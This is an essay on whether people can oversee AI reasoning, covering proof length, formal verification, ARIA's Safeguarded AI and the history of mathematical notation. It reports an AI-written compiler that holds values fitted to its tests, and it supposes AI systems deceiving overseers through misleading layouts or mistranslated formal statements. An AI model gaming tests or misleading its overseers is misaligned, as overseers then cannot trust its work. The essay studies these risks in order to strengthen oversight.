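The first three lines define a function that grows extremely fast. When its first argument is 1, the function doubles x. When it is 2, the function gives 2 to the power x. When it is 3, the function gives a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. A tower of five twos has nearly 20,000 digits. The value of f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

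D can be any property. The last two premises are that 1 has the property and that if a number has it, so does the next. It seems obvious that f(5, 5) has it. In first-order logic, however, the natural proof goes from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on up to f(5, 5). Boolos showed that every proof in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, more than anyone or anything could write down.

Second-order logic allows a proof of a page or two. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out in full and checks it with the proof assistant Isabelle. The idea is as follows:

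1. Call a set "inductive" if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next. Let N be the set of everything that belongs to all inductive sets.
2. N is itself inductive, so it contains 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. If x is in N, so is f(1, x). The first value, f(1, 1), is 2, and each later value is 2 more than the one before.
4. Suppose that f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. Then the same is true of f(n+1, x). Its first value is 2, and each later value comes from applying f(n, ...) to the one before, which is already in N.
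5. So f(5, 5) is in N.
6. By the last two premises, the things with property D form an inductive set. Everything in N belongs to every inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

The proof is short and does not require calculating f(5, 5), because its language allows statements about all inductive sets at once, which first-order logic does not. Because people so easily see that this argument is valid, Boolos concluded that they cannot be using anything like a standard first-order system to recognize valid arguments.

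The right notation helps machines too. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave the problem to automated theorem provers that work in higher-order logic. The provers could not solve it unaided. The researchers, who had Boolos's proof to guide them, then added only two definitions, one for an inductive set and one for the statement that f(x, y) is in the smallest such set. With these, several provers found short proofs and worked out the intermediate results themselves.

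In a more ordinary example, 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, so at least two of them share a house. Ketland estimates that a first-order proof of this without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols, which at 1,000 symbols per meter would stretch for 100 kilometers. With numbers and sets, the proof takes a few lines.

These results considerably strengthen the missing-tools view. A proof's length depends on the language it is written in as well as on the theorem, so the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof don't show that people could never read a proof of the same result. A few well-chosen definitions might make the proof much shorter.

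The fixed-limits view is still partly right. If the stronger theory is consistent and a program can list its proofs, Calude and Staiger's theorem applies to it too. Whichever theory people choose, infinitely many theorems will have no short proof in it. People can move to a stronger theory again, but each move usually requires them to accept stronger assumptions. Gödel's theorem also doesn't guarantee that the particular proof an overseer is checking will get any shorter.

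Someone also has to find the short proof. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, the machine could do a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing axioms. An overseer could use it to check whether a result has a proof short enough to read. Gödel thought such a machine was quite possible. Its existence would mean that P = NP, roughly that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P = NP is still an open question. Buss argues against the possibility because he considers mathematics inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together.

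### People and chess engines

As chess engines improved, they took over some of what human players contributed. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in which both could consult an engine. A month before, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without engines. He later wrote in the New York Review of Books that the machine had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

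In freestyle chess, players can use any engines and human help they like. Two American amateurs with three computers won a freestyle tournament in 2005, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov credited their skill in directing their machines to examine particular positions deeply. At that time, teams of people and engines could beat the strongest engines playing alone. People contributed long-term planning and a sense of where engines tended to go wrong.

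As engines improved, people had less to add. By the late 2010s, a player who overruled a top engine at ordinary playing speeds was much more likely to choose a worse move than a better one. People have more chance to contribute in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows engines. At the top level, nearly every game now ends in a draw. People may be adding almost nothing, or good play may lead to a draw anyway, in which case even a useful human contribution would rarely win a game.

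Checking a move is also different from contributing to it, because a contributor has to find something better, while a checker only has to tell whether the move is sound. If an engine finds a forced checkmate in three moves, a club player can confirm it by going through the opponent's replies, even if they would never have found it themselves. When an engine rates one quiet move slightly above another, the player usually can't confirm the judgment this way. They can consult a second engine, but it may make the same mistake.

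The decline in what people contribute to human-engine chess teams is some evidence, but not proof, that they can't check the engine's moves. A player who could reliably spot an engine's mistakes would still improve the team by vetoing them. The strength of this evidence depends on how many mistakes engines still make. Chess players also find out who won, whereas the overseer of an AI system may never learn whether an approved answer was right.

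### What should happen as systems improve

The fixed-limits view predicts that a good new tool will let people check more advanced AI reasoning, but that the reasoning will again exceed what they can check as systems improve. W(T, t), the share of wrong answers that people accept with the tool, should start below W(0, t), the share they accept without it, and rise towards that level as stronger systems supply the answers. Further improvements to the tool should reverse less and less of this rise.

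Answers that come with a short witness are an exception. Multiplying Cole's factors would take the same hour no matter how clever the person or machine that found them. The prediction is therefore about tasks where checking takes more work as the reasoning gets harder. If people kept catching errors on such tasks in the same amount of time, through several generations of stronger systems, that would be strong evidence against the view.

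Experimenters can also vary the time allowed, t, to learn which limit makes people miss errors. If people catch many more errors in a week than in an hour, lack of time is at least part of the problem. If extra weeks, training and colleagues make no difference, a limit on concepts becomes more plausible, though a missing tool could produce the same result. McGinn himself calls long failure "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

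## Whether a machine-checked proof can replace understanding

The missing-tools and fixed-limits views disagree about whether people can come to understand advanced AI reasoning. Supporters of the certificate view think an overseer often doesn't need to understand it, as long as a trusted kernel accepts a proof of the right statement. Some philosophers and mathematicians object that an argument nobody understands lacks what makes a proof worth having, and perhaps isn't a proof at all.

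The certificate view relies on David Hilbert's definition of a proof from about a hundred years ago. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out this definition. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, ..., Aₙ that ends with the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ, then Aᵢ". Lean's kernel applies a definition of the same kind, with a richer set of rules.

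### An untrusted searcher and a trusted checker

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes the case for machine-checked proofs of software. AI systems now write programs faster than people can review them, and he argues that testing can't make up the difference, because whoever writes a program can fit it to the tests. He cites a 100,000-line compiler that Claude agents wrote in two weeks. It can compile real programs, but de Moura reports that it also contains fixed values put there to satisfy its test suite. Those values wouldn't satisfy a proof, which has to cover every possible input.

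De Moura wants people to trust only a kernel of a few thousand lines, short enough to audit completely. He also thinks no company should supply both the AI and the checker, because it would have a conflict of interest.

At the organization that develops Lean, Kim Morrison tried this out on zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Claude, with little human guidance, rewrote the library in Lean and proved, in simplified notation, that

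decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and any data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or about a gigabyte. Tests could never establish this, since there are far too many possible files to try. To use the result, an engineer has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but can leave the proof to the kernel.

Mike Dodds, of the software company Galois, and Evan Miyazono, of the non-profit Atlas Computing, coined the term "scalable formal oversight" for using formal methods to supervise AI systems. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel gives the simple example of a user who asks an AI system to build a calculator app and then prove that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behavior. The approach also includes programs that monitor an AI agent while it works and block actions that break formal rules.

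Supporters expect this method to keep up with stronger AI systems. *Proofs Are Going to Get Cheap* (2026), a digest of a lecture by Dodds, predicts that these systems will write code that is harder for people to review, but will also be better at proving things about it. If that is right, formal proofs, like Cole's factors, are an exception to the main prediction of the fixed-limits view, provided the statement is correct and the kernel is sound.

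Until recently, the main obstacle was the amount of work proofs required. seL4, the core of an operating system, has 8,700 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 165,000 lines. The computer scientist Alastair Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then turned to random testing, which was much easier to apply to large programs. In a 2026 account of his career, he writes that AI may now make proofs practical. At worst, a language model's bad proofs waste time and computing power.

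People still have to decide what the system should prove. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. It fits on one line, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. Miranda argues that an overseer therefore needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which are much shorter than the proof. He admits that people can read even those carelessly, and that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

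De Moura, in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, adds that the overseer has to read the formal statement itself. An AI system could translate it into plain English, but a mistake or deliberate deception in the translation would come where accuracy matters most. The certificate view therefore depends on notation that people can read, even though they don't have to read the proofs.

### Proofs about what an AI system will do

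*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach from programs to an AI system's effects on the world. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is accurate.

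Because nobody can predict the world exactly, the guarantee may be a limit on probability. For an AI system that controls an electricity grid, one such specification is

P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

where ε is a small extra risk that people have agreed to accept. The world model supplies both probabilities, so a poor model can make the guarantee worthless even if the proof is valid.

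For systems that change continuously, a short witness can sometimes replace a long proof. Let x be the distance between the grid's frequency and its target, and suppose a controller halves x every second. Define V(x) = x². Since (x/2)² = x²/4, V falls to a quarter of its value each second, and it is zero only at the target. This shows, without simulating any cases, that the frequency approaches the target from any starting point. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. A suitable V for a real grid is very hard to find, but researchers can train a neural network to represent one and then check that it has the required properties. As with Cole's factors, finding the witness takes far more work than checking it.

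The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on these ideas since 2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed at first. He wanted to show that AI could run important systems under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. The programme has since changed a good deal:

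- In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a plan to train specialized AI systems for the work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for training went to software tools.
- ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy grids and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, and events had ruled that out.
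- Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. As Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes it, the programme now aims to build open-source tools with which large numbers of AI agents can produce verified work. It ends in late 2027.

Donaldson is running Keystone, one of the new cybersecurity projects, with colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL. They want to prove that the software running a language model for many users computes exactly the function defined by the model's weights. Few large programs have a specification this clear, but the proof would show only that the software runs the model correctly, not that the model's answers are true or safe. For now, the programme is mostly testing proofs about software, and the larger hope of proving that an AI system's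 actions are safe remains untested.

Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding tools that help people audit them. ARIA's programme is built on the certificate view, but it also depends partly on the missing-tools view being right.

### Whether a proof needs a human reader

Philosophers were debating proofs that nobody could read long before AI systems began writing proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof has to be "surveyable", meaning that a person can look it over and verify it. Nobody had done that for the computer's part. Mathematicians accepted that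 part because they believed the computer had worked properly, which Tymoczko compared to relying on an experimental result. He argued that they could call the result a theorem only if they changed what they meant by "proof".

Tymoczko illustrated the danger of accepting proofs on authority with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius named Simon proves many results in the ordinary way, then begins to announce that some proofs are too long to include but that he has verified them himself. The others can reconstruct only some of these results, but they trust him so much that they accept them all, and "Simon says" becomes a standard justification. Tymoczko thought that computers were also a kind of authority. It is reasonable to rely on them and not on Simon only if people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

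Two replies appeared in 1980. Paul Teller, in *Computer Proof*, argued that people need surveyability to recognize a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. On his account, Appel and Haken had used a new way of checking a proof without changing the concept of proof.

In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that ordinary proofs often contain calculations too. Anyone who relies on a calculation assumes that the method is sound, that the instructions implement it properly, that the person or machine followed them, and that the reported result is the one obtained. A reader who checks Cole's factors by hand makes the same assumptions about their own arithmetic.

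For an overseer, these replies are persuasive. Someone who tried to read the 165,000 lines about seL4 would almost certainly miss more errors than a proof assistant's well-tested kernel would. But Simon's story is still a good warning about AI systems that offer only their word. An AI system that supplies a formal proof differs from Simon because strangers can check its work. Neal McBurnett did this with a large set of mathematical results that OpenAI had released. He writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that he downloaded all the formal proofs and checked them with his own tools, "not that I understood any of them". He had to trust Lean and his computer, but not OpenAI or its model.

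In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians should judge their work by how far it advances human understanding. He thought people were uneasy about the four-color proof because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, and that doubts about the proof's correctness had little to do with it.

Thurston's account of his own career gives good reason to think that a correct proof can leave a research community worse off when explanations lag behind results, although it is one person's account of two fields. Early in his career, he proved a series of important theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. Other mathematicians soon began leaving the field and advising students to avoid it. Thurston thought one reason was that he had written for experts in a style that few people could learn from. When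 he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought, and many of them went on to prove results of their own.

In December 2026, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede applied a similar standard to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced it with Claude, had released the certified code without a paper explaining it, as Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue roughly as follows:

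1. Proofs have a special status because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's testimony. In principle, a reader can go back and check everything alone.
2. To do that, people have to be able to grasp a proof and share it with one another.
3. The usual account holds that ordinary proofs are good because someone could turn them into formal ones, which makes the formal proof the ideal.
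4. The flood of AI-written formal proofs gives mathematicians a reason to choose a different ideal, on which a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight.
5. The Riemann proof gives them neither, so it isn't a proof in this sense.

The fifth step follows from the fourth, but the fourth is a proposal about what mathematicians should value, and an overseer may value other things. De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that ordinary proofs often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, so being intelligible doesn't make a proof more likely to be right. McBurnett's experience also weakens the link between the first two steps. He could check proofs he didn't understand without trusting whoever produced them, although he did rely on an instrument. Tymoczko and his critics disagreed about whether that counts as checking a proof alone.

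### What an overseer needs to understand

Mathematicians want to understand a proof because it may give them ideas for other problems, and often because they are curious. Overseers may share those motives, but their job gives them different ones, because they have to notice when the system has answered the wrong question, apply a result safely and predict where the system will fail next.

The zlib theorem shows how a system can prove the wrong property. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy the same equation, so the equation doesn't establish that files get smaller. Claude's version also passed the library's existing tests, so this isn't a flaw in the project, but someone who trusted the equation alone could accept a program that compresses nothing.

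People often discover such problems while working on a proof. A statement that is surprisingly easy to prove may be too weak, and one that nobody can prove may not match the program. An audience member at Dodds's lecture worried that people would lose these clues once AI systems did all the proving. De Moura expects the clues to remain available, because an AI system will get stuck when an assumption is wrong and can report it. That should work for false statements but less well for true statements that are too weak, because the system can prove those without getting stuck.

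*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (Galois, 2025) describes a related problem that Dodds met when he had Claude translate one of his old research papers into Lean. Claude made rare conceptual mistakes that produced no error message, wrote its misunderstanding into comments in the code, and later relied on those comments. Dodds needed his own experience to find these mistakes, and fixing them took so long that he thinks the project would have been quicker by hand. More than half of the code was definitions, and the kernel can't check whether those match the paper's intended meaning. AI systems have improved a great deal since then and probably make fewer such mistakes, but an overseer still has to be able to recognize one. Donaldson suspects that constant help from AI will leave fewer people with that depth of expertise.

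Applying a result safely can require very little understanding of its proof. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate, li(x), by less than

√x · ln(x) / 8π

If the Riemann hypothesis is true, Schoenfeld's limit applies to the difference between the number of primes up to x and the logarithmic integral's estimate of that number. For x = 1,000,000, the limit is about 550, and the actual difference is about 130. A machine-checked proof of the hypothesis would let mathematicians use the limit without assuming the hypothesis, even if nobody could yet explain why it is true.

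When a theorem is about a machine, though, understanding the proof can still matter. Suppose an engineer wants to compress a two-gigabyte file with the verified zlib. The theorem doesn't cover a file that large, and its statement doesn't explain why. De Moura, who knows how the proof works, says the limit is a by-product of the way Claude built the proof. An overseer can learn from the statement alone where the guarantee stops, and one who also understands the proof can tell whether there is a real danger beyond that point.

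In other cases, even a perfect understanding of the proof wouldn't help. Encryption software can produce the right output and still reveal a secret key through small differences in how long it takes to run. A proof that covers only the output doesn't rule out timing leaks, and people notice the omission only if they know how attackers work.

A machine-checked proof helps least in predicting the system's next failure. An overseer who sees only the proofs that the kernel has accepted will see a perfect record, even if the kernel rejected 99 of every 100 that the system proposed. That record is no evidence that the system is reliable or honest. This hardly matters as long as every answer comes with a proof, but it matters a great deal when the same system gives medical or political advice that no kernel can check. The overseer would learn more from the rejected attempts, so it makes sense to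 keep them.

For oversight, then, a machine-checked proof can often replace an understanding of the argument, but overseers still need to understand the question and the situation in which people will use the answer.

### Where the views part

Five disagreements separate the certificate view, its critics, the missing-tools view and the fixed-limits view:

- What past tools changed. The missing-tools view treats numerals and microscopes as evidence that new tools can extend human understanding, while defenders of fixed limits reply that someone still had to take in the results.
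- How a checker earns trust. De Moura relies on a kernel that is short enough to audit. Tymoczko thought that trust in a computer had to rest on evidence of its reliability, as trust in an instrument does.
- Whether formal statements match people's intentions. Miranda thinks that checking a statement is far cheaper than checking a proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, stresses the gaps between the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality.
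- Whether people catch up with what machines find. The missing-tools view says that they will, and the fixed-limits view says that they won't. Supporters of certificates can accept either outcome for a particular proof, but they need enough people who understand the subject to write and judge the next statement.
- How much reasoning people can put into a formal language. Miranda sees no reason in principle to exclude even love. Von Hippel is more cautious, and says that formal oversight would not stop a model from teaching someone how to make a chemical weapon.

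## What mathematical notation has changed in practice

Defenders of the missing-tools view often cite numerals and calculus as notations that extended human understanding. An overseer needs to know whether a notation let people check results that nobody could check before, or only let them check the same results faster. Both have happened, but faster checking has been more common.

### One multiplication in two notations

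Take 48 × 37. In the purely additive style of Roman numerals, which writes four as IIII instead of IV, 48 is XXXXVIII and 37 is XXXVII. To multiply them on paper, a person multiplies each of the eight symbols in one numeral by each of the six in the other. That makes 48 small products, but only six different facts:

| Fact | Times used | Total |
|---|---|---|
| X × X = C | 12 | 1,200 |
| X × V = L | 7 | 350 |
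| X × I = X | 17 | 170 |
| V × V = XXV | 1 | 25 |
| V × I = V | 5 | 25 |
| I × I = I | 6 | 6 |

The person then has 50 symbols and replaces groups of them with symbols of higher value, five I's with a V, two V's with an X and so on, until MDCCLXXVI (1,776) remains.

Multiplying 48 by 37 in decimal numerals takes only four digit products: 8 × 7 = 56, 40 × 7 = 280, 8 × 30 = 240 and 40 × 30 = 1,200, which add up to 1,776. But the person has to know the product of every pair of digits from 1 to 9, which is 45 facts.

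Fewer steps leave fewer places to slip. If a person gets one product in a hundred wrong, the chance of getting all 48 right is 0.99^48, or about 62%. For four products it is about 96%. People probably misremember 8 × 7 more often than X × V, but they would have to get more than 11% of the digit products wrong to lose the advantage. (This ignores mistakes in adding up.)

The advantage of decimal notation over Roman numerals eventually stops growing as numbers get larger. A decimal digit corresponds on average to two and a half Roman symbols, since 0 needs none and 9 needs five. Long multiplication in Roman style therefore takes about 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25, times as many products, provided someone invents symbols for the higher powers of ten. Multiplying Cole's factors of 2^67 − 1 would take 672 products instead of 108. A check that takes an hour in decimal would take most of a working day, but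 a patient person could still do it.

Nobody could have checked Cole's factorization of 2^67 − 1 with tally marks, because writing that number at one stroke per second would take more than four trillion years. In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, Zhang and Norman (1993) state that a system that groups numbers by powers of a base needs a number of symbols proportional to the logarithm of the number of tally marks. Grouping by powers, which the Romans and Egyptians already did, therefore made Cole's check possible, and place value made it more convenient.

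Dirk Schlimm and Hansjörg Neth's *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices* (2008) models addition and multiplication step by step in Roman and Arabic numerals, counting elementary operations such as reading a symbol, writing one or recalling a fact. Roman numerals required less memory but more reading and writing. Schlimm and Neth concluded that the two notations are more alike as tools for calculating than most people assume. Their simulation counts steps, so it can't show how often people would make mistakes.

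Zhang and Norman explain where decimal numerals save effort. They divide the multiplication of two terms, such as 40 × 30, into five steps:

1. Find the power of ten in each term (one and one).
2. Add the powers (two).
3. Find the value of each digit (4 and 3).
4. Multiply the values (12).
5. Attach the power to the result (12 hundreds, or 1,200).

In decimal numerals, position shows the power, so a person can do steps 1, 2 and 5 by looking at the page and writing in the right column. Only steps 3 and 4 depend on memory. Greek numerals used a different letter for each multiple of each power. Forty was μ and thirty was λ, and nothing in the shape of μ indicates a four or a ten, so all five steps must be done in the head. Zhang and Norman (1995), in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems*, use this difference to model arithmetic as constantly combining information on the page with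 information in the mind. They add that a larger base means larger tables to memorize, so no system reduces every kind of work at once.

These are analyses of notations, and experiments with people are rarer. In *Learning Number Notations*, Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025) repeatedly showed 204 adults the first twelve numerals of an invented system without explaining the rules. Half saw a system with place value and half saw one that worked like Roman numerals. Both groups could then compare numerals, including ones they had never seen, but the Roman-like system had a small advantage. An earlier experiment by Krajcsi and Szabó, which did explain the rules, found that people also added better in a Roman-like system. Neither experiment tested multiplication, where place value should help most, but they suggest that decimal numerals, though more powerful, require more learning.

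### The counting board and the written record

The comparison so far is a little unfair to the Romans, who calculated on a counting board and used numerals only to write down the result. The board had something like place value, since a counter's position gave its value. According to World History Commons' *History of Pre-Modern Math*, the numerals suited the board well because each line or space corresponded to a Roman symbol, and the methods for multiplying resembled modern ones.

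A counting board kept no record of the steps in a calculation. PIMS's *How did the Romans Calculate?* mentions a German textbook of 1550 that writes out 199 times 653 equals 129,947 but leaves the intermediate steps as patterns on the board. Anyone who doubted the answer had to redo the whole calculation. The same was true when Lucas tested a prime by moving pawns. Multiplication on paper leaves the partial products visible, so a second person can check each line and find the error. This is probably the biggest change that written arithmetic made to checking.

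Decimal numerals made calculations easier to check only when people also had a cheap surface to write on and a habit of leaving their working visible. Early users in India and the Arab world often calculated on a board covered with dust, rubbing out figures as they went. Al-Uqlidisi, writing in Damascus in 952, adapted their methods to ink and paper so that the figures would remain.

Europeans were slow to switch to Hindu-Arabic numerals. *Figuring Out* (Danna, 2021) traces their spread through a database of more than 1,200 manuals of practical arithmetic from the late thirteenth century to the end of the sixteenth. Italian merchants adopted the numerals early, but Danna finds, in a book that uses the same database, that the numerals took nearly three centuries to become established in northern Europe. They were spread mostly by merchants, schoolmasters and artisans.

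People kept the old methods for practical reasons. The historian Jessica Marie Otis explains in History Today's *A Brief History of English Numeracy* that people could use a counting board without being literate, and that it could handle English money, which mixed units of ten, twelve and twenty. Written arithmetic became more common when more people could read and printers sold textbooks for a few shillings. Institutions changed even more slowly. The English Exchequer, which recorded debts as notches on sticks, decided in 1783 to stop using them but waited until 1826, when the last officials who profited from the old system had retired.

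### How spacing changes the errors people make

Whitehead's claim that good notation lets people reason "by the eye" has a drawback, which an experiment on algebra measured directly. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, asked students to judge whether equations were true for all values of the letters. The equations mixed addition and multiplication, and the students knew that multiplication comes first. Landy and Goldstone varied only the spacing, which has no mathematical meaning. Here is an equation of the kind they used, in two versions:

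```
a + b*c + d   =   b + a*d + c      spacing that fits the rule
a+b * c+d     =   b+a * d+c        spacing that conflicts with it
```

The equation is false. If a, b, c and d are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the left side is 11 and the right side is 9. Someone who does the additions first will read both sides as (a + b) × (c + d) and accept the equation. The close spacing of the letters in the second version makes that mistake more likely.

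Each student judged 240 such equations. When the order of operations affected the answer, accuracy was 93.7% with helpful spacing and 55% with misleading spacing, which is barely better than guessing. Of the 44 students in the analysis, 43 did better on these equations with helpful spacing. When the order made no difference, spacing changed accuracy by only 2 percentage points. So misleading spacing changed which operation the students did first, rather than just making the equations harder to read.

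The students learned after every answer whether they had been right, but the effect had only shrunk to 14 points by the end of the session. Some students realized that the spacing had influenced them, while others believed they had followed the rule throughout.

In three further experiments, Landy and Goldstone drew ovals around parts of an equation, used terms with similar shapes, and chose letters that are neighbors in the alphabet. Each change also made students more likely to group the wrong terms, though the last two had much smaller effects. Landy and Goldstone suggest that people start from the groups they see and look at individual symbols only when they have to, rather than first reading the symbols and then applying the rules of algebra.

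Readers were more accurate with helpful spacing than with ordinary spacing, so a layout that follows the logic of an argument can improve checking. But relying on layout as a shortcut also makes readers accept false equations that look right. Spacing affected judgments of true and false equations about equally, so misleading spacing makes people accept more wrong answers and reject more right ones.

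An overseer therefore has a reason not to let an AI system choose the layout of its own arguments. If developers reward a system for winning approval, it could learn to use layouts that make weak steps look sound, even if nobody intends this. A simple precaution is to have a separate program set the spacing and grouping according to the structure of each expression, as programmers already do with code. Formal proofs can also mislead readers, because a familiar symbol can have an unfamiliar definition.

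### Newton's dots and Leibniz's d

Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently and used different notations. Newton imagined quantities changing over time and wrote ẏ for the rate at which y changes. Leibniz wrote dy for a tiny change in y, and dy/dx for the ratio of the changes in y and x. According to the usual story, British mathematicians kept Newton's dots out of loyalty, and British mathematics declined for a century while mathematicians on the continent advanced with Leibniz's better notation.

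The difference looks small in a simple example. Suppose y = u³ and u = x² + 1, and someone wants to know how fast y changes as x changes.

- Leibniz: dy/dx = dy/du × du/dx = 3u² × 2x = 6x(x² + 1)²
- Newton: ẏ = 3u²u̇ and u̇ = 2xẋ, so ẏ/ẋ = 6x(x² + 1)²

Both versions take about the same work, and a reader can check either. But Leibniz's shows which quantity changes with which, and du seems to cancel as in ordinary fractions, so the rule is easy to guess and remember. These advantages matter more in problems with many variables.

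The apparent cancellation can also mislead. Let x + y + z = 0, and write ∂x/∂y for the rate at which x changes with y while z stays fixed. That rate is −1, and so are ∂y/∂z and ∂z/∂x. Their product is −1, but a person who cancels the symbols like fractions gets 1.

Historians have found that notation was at most one cause of the decline of British mathematics. In *The Development of Newtonian Calculus in Britain, 1700–1800* (1989), Niccolò Guicciardini showed that British mathematicians did original work with Newton's methods in the first half of the century, including Brook Taylor's series and Colin Maclaurin's treatise of 1742. He also found that the move towards continental methods began in Scotland, Ireland and the military schools, before the Cambridge students who usually get the credit. In *Was Newton's Calculus a Dead End?* (1997), Judith Grabiner argued that continental mathematicians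 read Maclaurin and used his results, so Newton's dot notation evidently did not stop them.

People and institutions seem to have mattered more than the notation itself. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How Writing Changes Mathematical Thought*, the historian David Dunning says that Leibniz's symbols invited experiment, but he gives more weight to the collaborators who took them up and to successors such as Euler and Laplace, who made calculus the center of a discipline. England had no research community of that kind. When Cambridge students became frustrated with Newton's dots in the early nineteenth century, they could not simply switch, because older men set the examinations. George Peacock, one of those students, later became an examiner and used Leibniz's notation in the 1817 papers. The change was not complete until around the middle of the century.

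This history is a poor test of the effect of notation alone, because the two groups differed in so many other ways. It shows more clearly that a good notation can make results easy to calculate while the validity of the underlying argument remains in doubt. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that calculus treats a tiny quantity as something in one line of an argument and as nothing in the next. His objection applied to both the dot notation and the d notation. Mathematicians kept getting right answers with both for most of a century before they could give a rigorous reply.

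### Feynman diagrams

Richard Feynman's diagrams come closer to a notation that let people do something new. Physicists use them in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light interacts with charged particles. They usually can't solve the theory's equations exactly, so they add up contributions from increasingly complicated processes. When two electrons repel each other, for example, the largest contribution comes from exchanging one photon, and smaller ones come from exchanging two or more.

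Before Feynman's diagrams, physicists could easily leave a contribution out of their algebra. Sidney Dancoff did so in 1939 when calculating how electrons scatter, and got an infinite answer that seemed to count against the whole approach. Other physicists noticed the missing terms only about eight years later. Feynman drew one diagram for each contribution, with lines for the particles and junctions where they interact, and gave rules for turning each line and junction into a mathematical factor. A physicist who draws all the diagrams with a given number of junctions has a complete list of what to calculate, which a colleague can check by eye.

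Feynman's notation made some calculations much faster. In his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), Freeman Dyson recalled spending several months and hundreds of sheets of paper on a calculation that Feynman could do at a blackboard in half an hour.

Even so, other physicists had to be taught to use Feynman's diagrams, as David Kaiser recounts in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005). When Feynman presented his methods in 1948 to leading physicists, including Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac, the talk went badly because they couldn't tell what rules he was following. Dyson, who had spent a lot of time with Feynman, worked out how the diagrams followed from the accepted theory and in 1949 published instructions for using them. Young physicists working around Dyson at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton learned the technique, then took jobs elsewhere and taught it to others.

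Kaiser found that nearly all the early users had learned from someone who already knew the method. Soviet physicists could read the papers but had little personal contact with Western users in those years, and they adopted the method later. Textbooks followed in the mid-1950s. Kaiser also found that groups drew and interpreted the diagrams differently depending on who had taught them. Written instructions were not enough, and a notation that is now standard took several years to spread among experts.

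The diagrams also left some errors as hard to find as before. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published a small correction to the strength of the electron's magnetism, which involved seven diagrams. They got −2.973 for a number that should have been −0.328. They had the right list of contributions but made mistakes in calculating them, and nobody corrected the result until 1957, when André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield each redid the calculation. The next corrections in the series involve 72, 891 and 12,672 diagrams. Physicists now use computers to generate and evaluate these, because nobody can survey twelve thousand contributions, even in a notation that made seven manageable. The fixed-limits view predicts this pattern, although physicists got several decades of useful work from the diagrams first.

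### Notation for ideas that come from a machine

Numerals, calculus and Feynman diagrams all compress what people write and move work from memory to the page. People had to train for years, or wait for a generation of teachers, before they benefited. Similar tools may still be possible for overseers, and AI tutors might shorten the training. A harder problem is that the inventors of past notations already understood a good part of their subject.

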